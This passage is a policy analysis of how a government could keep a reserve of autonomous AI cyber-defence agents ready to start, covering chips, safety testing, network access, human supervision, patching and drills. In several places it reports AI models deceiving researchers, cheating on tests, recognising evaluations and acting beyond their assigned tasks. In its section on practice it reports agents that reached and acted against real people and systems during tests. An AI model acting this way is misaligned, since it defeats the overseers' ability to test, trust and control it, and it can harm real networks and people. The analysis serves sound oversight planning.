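Each start uses up some of the preparation. Kim and colleagues kept one partly started program waiting on each GPU, and replacing it after each use took 14 seconds. A different model requested before the replacement was ready took 33 seconds to start. The delay is small, but a reserve that had to start several kinds of agent in quick succession would need to prepare for each of them.

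All these researchers worked with a few servers or a single rack. Starting hundreds of racks would probably take longer, because some machines would fail and someone would have to find them, but the technical start should still take minutes.

Waiting for chips could take much longer. Suppose an attack doubles in size every two hours. It would grow by about 3% during a five-minute start, but about 4,000-fold during a day's wait for chips. Cutting the start from five minutes to one second would barely help a government still waiting for a cloud company to clear its machines.

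### How many chips 10,000 agents need

The best public figures come from a benchmark described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems, replays the work of real coding agents and adds more agents until responses become too slow. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, reports 57.5 agents per GPU on its GB300 system and 1.4 on the older H200.

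chips needed = number of agents ÷ agents per chip

| GPU | Agents per GPU | GPUs for 10,000 agents | Equipment | Power for the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 57.5 | 174 | 3 racks of 72 | About 0.16 megawatts |
| H200 | 1.4 | 7,143 | 893 servers of 8 | About 3.8 megawatts |

The estimate assumes that a defensive agent works like a coding agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Requests average about 27,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and contain at most 131,000. At least three quarters of the answers arrive at 30 tokens a second or faster, and 95% begin within ten seconds. NVIDIA gives the speed as 30 tokens a second, although the slowest level Artificial Analysis lists is 20.

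It also assumes that all 10,000 agents are active at once and that no GPU fails. The power figures leave out cooling, networking and other processors. The benchmark simulates the agents' tools, with a typical delay of one second, so a real reserve would need more computers to run the actual tools.

The gap between the two GPUs may be smaller than it looks. NVIDIA's engineers tuned the GB300 system themselves, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and says its setup may have more room for improvement.

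A second benchmark gives a similar result for recent chips. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) ran 384 agent sessions on eight B300 GPUs, or 48 per GPU. At that rate, 10,000 sessions would need 209 GPUs. Their sessions were longer, with half the requests above 88,000 tokens. They chose the load to show how the memory filled up, and did not measure the maximum number of agents that could run at a fixed speed.

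Longer tasks would require more chips, because the GPU has to keep a working record of each agent's text. In one test in *TripleKV* (2026), the records of 20 agents needed 127 gigabytes of memory, but only 32 were available. At high loads, up to half the active agents were waiting for their records to return from slower memory. Adding agents to full chips can reduce the total work done. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) compared 66 agent set-ups at 200 and 320 simultaneous requests, and 15 of them lost more than a tenth of their output at 320.

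Tripling the GB300 estimate to 522 GPUs, or eight racks, would leave room for longer tasks, a larger model and broken machines. On the same assumptions, a million agents would need about 52,000 GPUs, and it is much less clear that a government could keep that many idle.

### Keeping chips idle

Renting chips at the last minute would be risky. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares finding GPUs in early 2026 to booking the last flight out. The Decoder reports that the cloud company CoreWeave now asks smaller customers to sign three-year contracts, and that Bank of America expects demand to exceed supply until at least 2029.

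A government could instead own chips and hold them in reserve. Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for "strategic compute" in a May letter to congressional leaders, meaning a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technicians under government control. Lehane compares it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and argues that new models arrive within months while new computing capacity takes much longer. Lehane's example is the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, which was already in place when OpenAI's o3 model became available for national security research.

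OpenAI would benefit from this, because the government would need models to run on the new machines. But Lehane is right that chips have to be in place before an emergency, because an order placed during one would have to wait for the hardware, a building and a power supply.

Carroll, a Space Force major at Georgetown University, opposes stockpiling chips, arguing that it would cost enormous sums and compete with commercial demand, and that the stockpile might still be too small for a war with China. These objections are stronger for retraining, which Carroll says often takes thousands of GPUs, than for running a small reserve of agents.

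VEXXHOST, a cloud company, puts the price of an H200 at $30,000 to $40,000, so 7,143 of them would cost roughly $214 million to $286 million. If a GB300 GPU cost $120,000, an invented figure three times the higher H200 price, the 522 in the larger estimate would cost about $63 million. That is about a seventh of what the Army spent on its shell plant in Texas, but it excludes buildings, power and staff. Whether it is worth paying depends on the same test as for an idle vaccine factory.

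Chips also become outdated faster than factories. On this benchmark, one GB300 GPU does the work of 41 H200s, so a reserve bought a generation earlier would need far more space and power to do the same work. NVIDIA advertises up to 30 times more output per megawatt from its next system, Vera Rubin, at one high speed setting. Old chips can still run old models, but Quilici and colleagues found that chips of the H200's generation struggled to run Kimi K3, a new Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

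The owner could let researchers use the reserve on condition that it could stop their work at any moment. This would recover some of the cost and reveal broken machines, but the researchers might resist giving the chips back.

A war can use up the government's spare computing power before the standby AI starts. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that classified use of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for planning strikes, rose by 89% in one month during the campaign against Iran. SCSP (2026), a Washington think tank, says that the daily number of tokens rose by 4,425%, to about 45 times the earlier level, and wants the Pentagon to create a Strategic Compute Reserve. Maven is tool AI, so unless officials set chips aside for standby agents, the agents would have to compete for computing power with tools that commanders were already using.

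### Taking chips from other users

Carroll would rather have the military borrow commercial data centres in an emergency. The arrangement would be modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines agree in advance to provide aircraft to the military. The government would not have to buy the chips, and cloud companies would replace old ones as part of their ordinary business.

Displaced customers would bear some of the burden. A Federal Times (2023) article on a similar plan for satellites quotes a warning that the government would have to make companies "whole" if it took control of their business decisions. It also says that satellite operators can move capacity between customers almost seamlessly. Computing power is harder to move, because a customer may be halfway through a long training run and need time to save the results.

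Neither Carroll nor Lehane estimates how long a handover would take. The cloud company would have to identify the right machines, stop the customers' work, erase their data and connect the machines to the government's network. A contract could set a deadline for the handover, and the government could test whether the company can meet it by taking over a few racks without warning.

Secrecy makes borrowing harder. American rules require classified work to run in dedicated facilities under government control, and commercial data centres may employ foreign nationals. Carroll proposes using software to separate classified work from other work on the same site, but concedes that these controls are not foolproof. A standby agent would be an especially tempting target because a thief who copied its weights could study the defence and perhaps run the agent.

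Ordinary cloud reservations are a poor substitute. Amazon sells blocks of reserved GPU time, but a government can't predict when an emergency will happen, so it would have to pay for them all year. VEXXHOST, which has an interest in making Amazon look expensive, quotes Amazon's price for eight H200s as $39.80 an hour. At that rate, 7,143 GPUs would cost about $311 million a year, more than buying the chips. The American government's AI Action Plan calls for a market in which computing power trades like a commodity, which might let buyers pay only for an option to use it. Industry sources told MeriTalk that no such market existed when the plan came out.

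If the government had no contract for computing power, it could issue priority orders under the Defense Production Act. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) has studied how it might use them to acquire GPUs. These orders should work better for GPUs than for rocket motors, because most GPUs have civilian users. New GPUs would still have to be made and installed, so in a fast-moving emergency the government would need time on machines that were already running. It should settle beforehand whether it has the power to require this.

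### What public computing programmes offer

The closest precedent is a consortium that American agencies, companies and universities formed in March 2020 to share supercomputers with researchers studying COVID-19. It had a working system within a week, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), partly because it borrowed the National Science Foundation's existing process for reviewing proposals. It grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects.

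The consortium showed that owners will share machines quickly when they agree there is an emergency. But it had no formal operating agreements, so it could support only research that scientists were free to publish, which excluded work on cybersecurity and defence. Diverting the machines also delayed other research.

The council therefore proposed a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve, with contracts negotiated in advance, agreed triggers and regular exercises. A pilot office now exists, and NITRD, the federal body that coordinates computing research, lists pre-positioned resources and pre-approved access among its goals. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes an August 2024 exercise in which federal officials worked through two simulated crises. The latest activity NITRD lists is a workshop in March 2025.

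The pilot has concentrated on organisation, which also caused much of the delay in the vaccine response to Bundibugyo. It would need a further step to support standby agents, because agents fighting a spreading attack would need chips within minutes, whereas scientists can wait a week for their proposals to be reviewed.

### A prepared agent as a prototype vaccine

Developers of a prepared agent, like those of a prototype vaccine, build the general part in advance and add the part specific to the threat later. The model, the tools and the software that runs them correspond to the vaccine platform. The description of the attack, the map of the affected network and any extra training correspond to the antigen.

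Practice on known attacks can shorten the agent's preparation for a new one, much as work on MERS sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. If the agent has already removed several kinds of malicious software from test networks, its operators know which tools it needs and where it tends to go wrong, so they can adapt it to a related attack instead of starting again. This practice would help less against an attack that works in an entirely new way, as earlier vaccine work would against a virus from a family nobody had studied.

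The late part can be much faster for an agent than for a vaccine. Even the 100-day plan allows five weeks to adapt a vaccine and make the first batches, while an operator can give an agent a new description in minutes. The agent then needs safety testing, just as the vaccine needs trials, and there will be pressure to skip that testing.

The comparison is weakest when developers replace the model. An mRNA factory can use nearly the same process for years, but much of the preparation for an AI reserve applies only to one model on one kind of chip. Zhu and colleagues wrote their fast loading program for a single family of DeepSeek models and would have to adapt it for any other family. The quick weight updates in *Miles v0.1* work only with certain model designs.

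The new model Kimi K3, for example, was too big for a single server of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, so operators had to divide it among several. The method they used to divide it didn't work with a standard technique for speeding up answers, and Quilici and colleagues call the resulting performance "horrible". On AMD's MI355X chips, the model handled short, single requests from the first day, but the standard software was unusable for agents' long tasks during the first week.

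Engineers later fixed much of this, so a reserve could wait before switching models. But in an emergency during that first week, the more capable model would have run badly. The tools and instructions may also need changes, since a new model can respond differently to wording that suited the old one.

Keeping the old model avoids these failures, but the reserve then falls behind attackers, who can buy access to the latest models. Vaccines can also become outdated as viruses change, but attackers, unlike viruses, can study a defence in advance. If the reserve uses a public model, they can practise against it for as long as they like.

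It is safest to keep the old version ready to start until the new one has passed the same tests on the same chips. If a new model came out every four months and preparing it took two, the reserve would be a generation behind half the time. During those two months, the reserve would need storage for both versions and some spare chips for testing, which is a modest cost if it is only eight racks. The engineers who prepare new versions would have to stay on the payroll between emergencies, like the workers on a warm line.

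## Starting a standby AI capability: safety testing and access to the systems it defends

A government with a loaded model and reserved chips could start thousands of agents in minutes. It would still have to check that the agents were safe to release, give them access to the networks under attack, find people to supervise them and have their repairs installed. More chips would speed up very little of this work.

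### How long safety testing takes

Before releasing a model, its developer tests what it can do, how people might misuse it and whether it follows its instructions. AI companies don't appear to publish how many days this testing takes. Companies and governments announced several waiting periods in 2026, but these don't measure testing time.

Executive Order 14409, issued in June, set up a voluntary framework that gives the American government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Officials may need more or less time than that for their tests, which are in addition to the developer's own. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that the framework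 was still unpublished in October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

Thirty days is of little use without people to run the tests. In June the government pressed OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the necessary experts, PYMNTS reported. Khan is not a neutral judge of a rival administration, but a reserve would still need to hire such experts before an emergency.

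Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes a longer period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls for laws to slow the industry down, including a wait of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the wait applies to using the model in the company's own AI research. The wait is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Since the rule covers only research on future models, a government could test the new model for its reserve during the wait.

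The clearest case of tests changing a schedule is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model then because it had missed the company's safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar' for Safety*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

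A failed test can therefore cause a longer delay than the test itself. OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, but a reserve that had already deleted its old model would have had no safe model to start for one to two months.

More chips speed up the part of testing that machines can do. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in every 100,000 tasks, testers would need about 300,000 trial tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each task takes half an hour, 10,000 agents could finish the trials in 15 hours. Someone then has to recognise the mistake in the records. If software flagged 1% of the trials and a person needed ten minutes to check each one, this would take 500 hours of work, or ten hours for 50 trained people.

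The example also shows why small tests are not enough. A trial of 3,000 tasks would have only a 3% chance of revealing the mistake, but 10,000 working agents would make that mistake about once every five hours.

### Clearing an agent in advance

A government could clear most of a standby agent in advance, as regulators can with the unchanging part of a vaccine platform. Testers would assess the model, its tools, its permissions and the planned number of agents together in simulated attacks, and record exactly what they had tested. When a real attack came, they would check only the parts that had changed since then.

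Regulators reviewed COVID-19 vaccine data while the trials were still running. No regulator appears to offer a similar early review for AI. The closest arrangement is Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's and can start before a model is finished. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators.

The main objection is that an agent's behaviour depends on all its parts at once. A new vaccine on an mRNA platform is likely to share many of the platform's side effects, but nobody can predict as confidently which behaviours will survive a change to an AI model. An official who assumed that GPT-6.1 Astra would behave as well as GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong, even though both came from the same company and GPT-6.1 Astra was due only about a month later.

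Tests of the public version of a model may not carry over to the reserve either. Defensive work can involve looking for ways to break into a system, which public models are often set to refuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gives verified security professionals access without some of these safeguards. A standby agent would probably also need some safeguards removed, and testers would have to assess it without them.

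How much to retest depends on what has changed:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New description of the attack | The agent misreads it, or obeys instructions that the attacker has hidden in a file | A short trial on copies of infected machines |
| New tool or wider permission | The agent can do damage that was impossible before | Tasks that use the tool, and attempts to exceed the permission |
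| Further training | Any behaviour may change, including obedience | The full set of safety tests |
| New model | The same, and old instructions may no longer work | The full set, plus the controls for stopping it |
| More agents | Many make the same mistake at once or undo each other's repairs | A trial with the full number on a simulated network |

Further training requires more repeated safety testing than any other change, because most of the earlier clearance no longer applies. Retraining also takes days or weeks, so operators have two reasons to describe a new attack in the agent's instructions instead. If they expect to retrain, they could clear several versions in advance, each trained on a different type of attack.

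Testing with larger numbers of agents is harder to do beforehand because it uses the whole reserve and needs a simulated network big enough to occupy it. Extrapolating from a test of 100 agents could miss problems that appear only at scale. For example, 10,000 agents querying the same password server could bring it down and lock out the people trying to help, even though 100 might cause no trouble.

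A model that tries to deceive researchers may behave well when it recognises a test, even a good one. Passing safety tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI agent than for a vaccine, which can't recognise that it is being tested.

A government could reduce this risk by releasing the agents in stages, as CEPI proposes for vaccines authorised early. At first the agents might only read logs and disconnect infected machines from the network, a step that a person can reverse. Meanwhile, testers would check riskier actions, such as deleting files or changing software, and officials would permit them as results came in. The network would get some help within minutes, but if the attack destroys data quickly, the agents might achieve little before officials permit the riskier actions.

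### Getting into the defended networks

Companies own many of the networks that a government would want to protect, and a government's AI agent can't enter them just because an emergency has begun. The executive order of June created a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information on software flaws and repairs. Just Security points out that the clearinghouse is voluntary. Sharing information about a flaw is also much easier than letting a government's agent change the software.

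The agents first need credentials, the accounts and digital keys that let them log in. If operators issued permanent keys to thousands of agents, anyone who stole them could enter all the networks at once. It would be safer for each operator to register the reserve in advance and create keys only on activation. The keys would expire after a few hours and open only the systems the agents needed. Each operator would have to test this process and keep another way to issue keys in case an attack disabled its usual login system.

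A contract has to specify who can invite the agents into an operator's systems, which changes they can make without asking, what data they may copy and how the operator can remove them. Who may order the activation is still an open question. A standard contract could cover hundreds of operators, while a government that starts negotiating during an attack would have to reach agreement with each operator's lawyers separately.

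Liability is likely to be the hardest clause to agree on. If an agent finds malicious software on a computer that controls a power station and shuts the computer down, the station may stop supplying electricity, and its customers will want compensation. The operator may refuse access until it knows it won't have to pay. The government could accept liability for whatever the agents do within their agreed permissions, but if it covered every loss, the operator would have less reason to tell the government which computers were dangerous to shut down. One compromise would be to leave the operator liable for losses involving machines it had failed to list.

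That list is part of a network map, which records the machines, the software on each, how they connect and who is responsible for them. The map should also mark the machines that nobody can safely restart. Without it, the agents would have to explore the network first, and might mistake an unfamiliar but essential machine for the attacker's. Maps go out of date as quickly as the production estimates American companies gave the Pentagon in the Cold War, but tool AI in everyday use could keep them current. A complete map would also be very useful to an attacker, so the operator should keep it and release it only on activation.

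Project Glasswing gives some idea of how quickly organisations can sign up for AI help. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to let selected organisations look for flaws in important software with its Claude Mythos Preview model. It started with twelve major technology companies and added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by early June, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. But participants mostly used the model on their own software and could ignore its advice. Operators would probably take longer to agree to let a government's autonomous agents into their systems, because they would be giving up more control.

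### Supervising the agents

A government would probably require the agents to ask permission before some steps, such as erasing a server. The number of people on duty then depends on how often the agents ask:

supervisors on duty = agents × requests per agent per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

If 10,000 agents each ask a person about one action an hour, and each answer takes two minutes, about 333 people have to be on duty at any time. Covering all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40 hours takes 4.2 times as many, or about 1,400. If the agents asked only about the tenth of those actions that were hardest to reverse, about 140 people would be enough.

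Too few supervisors can make the agents useless or dangerous. If only 100 people were on duty in the first case, they could answer 3,000 of the 10,000 requests that arrived each hour. The agents would have to wait in a growing queue or act without permission. Supervisors facing a long queue may also start approving requests without reading them.

There is little evidence on how fast a government could recruit these people. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos had found. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Both companies are rich, and Anthropic already employs the people it is moving. A government would also have to teach its supervisors how the agents fail, and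 perhaps wait for security clearances.

A standby AI capability could draw on part-time reservists from private companies, who already know the networks. But in a widespread attack, their employers would need them too. The regional plans in the Nifty Nugget exercise had the same problem, because they counted on the same transport aircraft.

### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Many attacks exploit a flaw in software. To repair it, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch (a corrected piece of the software), test it and install it on every affected machine. The developer usually writes the patch, and the organisations that use the software install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster than repairing them.

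*The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a tool made by the security company Chainguard used Mythos to find and confirm more than a dozen flaws in a single open-source project in one six-hour run. Most of these flaws would let an attacker run commands without logging in. Hendrix and Faler report that, across all software, more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025.

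In Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported software flaws faster than maintainers fixed them. By 22 May, it had told open-source maintainers about 530 flaws it rated serious, and they had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to send reports more slowly.

By 2 November, Anthropic's public register showed 37,966 findings of all severities, of which 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the register had grown by almost 12,000 findings in eight weeks, while the number of fixes rose by 15.

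Those totals make the programme look worse than it is. Maintainers can't fix what nobody has reported to them, and Anthropic had published only 7,349 of the findings. Most of these had joined the public list since September, so their maintainers had had less than the 90 days the software industry customarily allows before publishing a flaw's details. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own software without appearing in the register. But the older findings were being fixed slowly too. The public list already had 2,736 entries on 8 September. Even excluding the few hundred that Anthropic had withdrawn, the 217 fixes would cover less than a tenth of them.

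Checking possible flaws takes much of the time. Anthropic said on 8 October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The company began letting maintainers do more of the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not security flaws. This is a small sample from one project, but a defensive agent that was wrong as often would waste the time of the people it was meant to help.

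AI can also write patches for security flaws, but a study co-authored by Keith Hoodlet found that about half of these patches don't work (Bressers, 2026, podcast, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*). An agent would need to test its patch against the original attack, and a person would still need to review it.

Organisations patch software faster when they own it. Anthropic reported that business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A standby agent should therefore work quickly on software that the operator wrote, and much more slowly on a product whose developer has to approve the change.

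### Why operators install patches slowly

A patch protects a system only after the operator installs it. In Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, the median time to patch was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the American government's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38%, according to Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026). Moody's, the credit rating company, found that known exploited flaws took a median of 87 days to patch, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

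Attackers are much faster. The security company Rapid7 found that in the third quarter of 2026 they began using serious flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). In 71% of cases, exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The companies measured different sets of flaws, so the figures can't simply be subtracted, but the typical organisation seems to be exposed for weeks.

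These are times for ordinary work, and operators could go faster in an emergency. They would not have to fix everything. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, find that real attacks concentrate on a small share of flaws, so agents could start with those. They would not have to fix every machine either. If each infected machine infects *R* others on average, the attack stops growing once more than 1 − 1/*R* of the vulnerable machines are protected. For *R* = 4, that is three quarters. (The formula assumes that the attack spreads at random, and an attacker who chooses targets can still do great harm to the last quarter.)

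Installing patches too quickly can also do harm. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and others, and Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that linked the outages to the rush to install patches. A bad patch installed by 10,000 agents could do more damage than the attack. One precaution is to install the patch on 1% of machines, then 10%, then half, and then the rest, with a pause between stages. Three six-hour pauses would add only 18 hours.

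Operators can prepare by keeping spare machines that take over during a restart, testing that they can reverse a patch, and deciding who may approve a patch at night. Hospitals and power companies need these preparations most because they can't switch off their systems at will. If a patch has to wait, agents can still block the attacker's connections or disable the vulnerable feature.

### The complete start-up

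The table assumes a trained model exists and someone has ordered the activation. Preparation means the contracts, keys, maps and supervisors are in place, the chips are reserved, and testers have cleared the agent for use against a similar attack. The last column separates published figures from this report's estimates.

| Step | Without preparation | With preparation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain chips | 1–7 days | 0–1 hour | Estimates |
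| Start the model | 1–5 minutes | Under 1 to 21 seconds | Published measurements on small systems |
| Adapt the agent to the attack | 1 hour–21 days | 10 minutes–3 days | Estimates; the high figures include retraining |
| Test it | 14–60 days | 4 hours–3 days | Estimates |
| Agree contracts and liability | 15–60 days | 0–1 day | Estimates |
| Issue keys and map the networks | 7–30 days | 10 minutes–1 day | Estimates |
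| Find and train supervisors | 14–60 days | 1–12 hours | Estimates |
| Write and test the patch | 3–30 days | 4 hours–3 days | Estimates, around Anthropic's published average of 14 days without preparation |
| Install the patch | 43–87 days | 1–14 days | Published medians without preparation; estimates with it |

Several of these steps can run at the same time, but the agents have to be adapted before testers can assess them, and operators are unlikely to hand over keys and maps before they have a contract. Without preparation, the agents could therefore start work after 22 to 90 days, with access taking the longest. Preparation could cut that to about four hours to six days, nearly all of it for adapting and testing.

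Installing the patch is the longest step in both cases. If installation can begin only after the agents have started and someone has written the patch, the whole response takes 68 to 207 days without preparation and about 1.3 to 23 days with it. The true upper limits are higher because 43 and 87 days are medians, so half of all cases take longer. They would also be higher if the agent failed its tests.

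Even four hours is too slow for some attacks. An attack that doubles every two hours would be four times as large by then, and within six days it would have infected every machine it could. Only agents that testers had already cleared to isolate machines without a further test would be useful against it. Installing the patch would still take at least a day. Preparation for that has to happen at each operator, and a government that owns the chips and the model may have no authority there.

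## Keeping an AI capability practised without deploying it

A munitions line stays ready by making missiles, and a vaccine factory can stay ready by making other vaccines. Neither activity uses up the reserve, since the missiles are stored and the other vaccines protect people in normal times. Autonomous AI agents are harder to keep ready because the government has chosen to hold back the regular work that would keep them in practice. Defending networks every day would take the agents out of reserve, but if they never run, they may be as hard to start as the idle Stinger line.

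An idle AI model has one advantage over an idle factory because the stored file does not change, while factory workers retire and forget their skills. But while the model is stored, supervisors lose practice, contracts lapse, operators replace their machines and attackers get better models. People can rehearse some of their own work without the agents, but it is harder to find out whether the agents would still do what their owner expects.

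A government could practise in four ways:

| Method | What it keeps ready | What it leaves untested | How close it comes to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated networks | Model, chips, tools and large numbers of agents | Real machines and their operators | Not deployed, if nothing can get out |
| Scheduled drills on real networks | Keys, maps, contracts and supervisors | Large numbers of agents, dangerous actions | Deployed for a few hours at a time |
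| Continuous use on one narrow task | Chips, software and a small staff | Other tasks, sudden growth | Always deployed, within limits |
| Supply to selected defenders | The defenders' skill with the model | The government's own activation | Always deployed, by other people |

### Simulated networks

The AI Cyber Challenge showed how well autonomous defenders can work under controlled conditions. In the 2025 final, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave the seven teams 54 million lines of code with 70 planted flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The teams' systems had to find and fix the flaws without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest.

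The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. (On its results page, DARPA gives higher success rates of 86% and 68%. These match the same counts divided by 63, the number of challenges in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.)

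DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task, counting bug reports and patches as separate tasks. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw they found. Even at the higher figure, the work is cheap enough to repeat every month.

Patching in the contest was much faster than the two-week average in Project Glasswing, partly because no maintainer had to approve the patch and no operator had to install it. A simulation like this one mostly exercises the part of the response that AI already does quickly.

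Simulated networks also become too easy as models improve. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building and securing one called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. The institute's chief executive had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Once every new model succeeds, a simulation is much less useful for choosing between them, so a reserve would need people who keep building harder ones.

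These tests measured attack rather than defence, and no security team was watching the network. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. So the results don't show how the models would do against a defended company, or how well a standby agent would defend one.

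A government could fill that gap by using the attacking model as an opponent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, so 100 practice attacks would cost about $17,000 in model use. The reserve's agents could play the missing defenders. Testers could then measure how often the agents stopped the attack and how much of the network they broke in the process.

Good results in a simulation can still mislead, since an agent may recognise the test. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent in an isolated test environment that identified the institute and one of its operators despite precautions. The institute also found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, and an agent that cheats may look more capable than it is.

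Practice in a simulation can also become deployment by accident. In August the institute disclosed that agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. Stratfor's *Cyber* (2026) reports that the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to deceive the people they dealt with. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The safest practice network would have no internet connection, but agents that rely on online tools would then have to practise with copies of them.

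### Drills on real networks

In June 2026 the British government described trials of leading AI models in its own cyber defence. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) gives the reason: tests in artificial environments provide only a limited understanding of real use. (DSIT is Britain's technology ministry, and the NCSC is its National Cyber Security Centre.)

In a drill, an operator could place a harmless program on a few of its machines and ask the government to activate the reserve. The agents would need temporary keys and an up-to-date map of the network to find the program, and a supervisor would have to approve isolating the machines. Four eight-hour drills a year would put agents on the network for 32 hours, or less than 0.4% of the year.

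Even a short drill can do damage. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, points out that defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A faulty patch can cut off remote access for all staff, and a new firewall rule can stop part of the business. The NCSC suggests judging automated actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, a drill could include isolating a spare laptop, but probably not changing the main firewall. The riskiest actions would remain untested outside a simulation.

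Drills would also tend to give optimistic results, because the operators who volunteer are likely to have the best maps and the most confident staff. A government could correct for this by paying operators with worse maps and less confident staff to take part.

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve offers one way to pay for drills. It consists of private companies that have agreed in advance to help governments and EU bodies recover from major cyberattacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it with a €36 million EU contribution, according to the European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* says that services not needed for an attack can be converted into preparedness services, which focus on preventing and responding to incidents.

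A contract for a standby AI capability could work the same way, with supervisors' unused hours going to drills. The companies would get regular work and the government would get evidence of whether they were ready. The Baltimore vaccine plant provided neither in its idle years. But an hour spent on a drill in October isn't available to respond to an attack in December, so the contract would have to keep some hours back until the end of the year or include extra hours for practice.

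### Continuous use on one narrow task

A small number of agents could work continuously on one bounded job, such as removing known malicious software from one ministry's office laptops. If the reserve had eight racks of chips, the job could move to a different rack each week, so each rack would do real work one week in every eight. Faulty machines would show up early, and a few supervisors would become familiar with the agents' mistakes.

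Keeping some AI agents working on routine jobs is similar to making seasonal flu vaccines in a factory kept ready for pandemics, but the practice carries over less well. An mRNA factory uses much the same process for seasonal and pandemic vaccines. An agent that cleans laptops gets no experience with the computers that control a power station, and running 100 agents is little preparation for starting another 9,900.

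The NCSC recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. This would be tool AI in the sense used here, and it would keep the chips and some of the staff busy without practising autonomous action.

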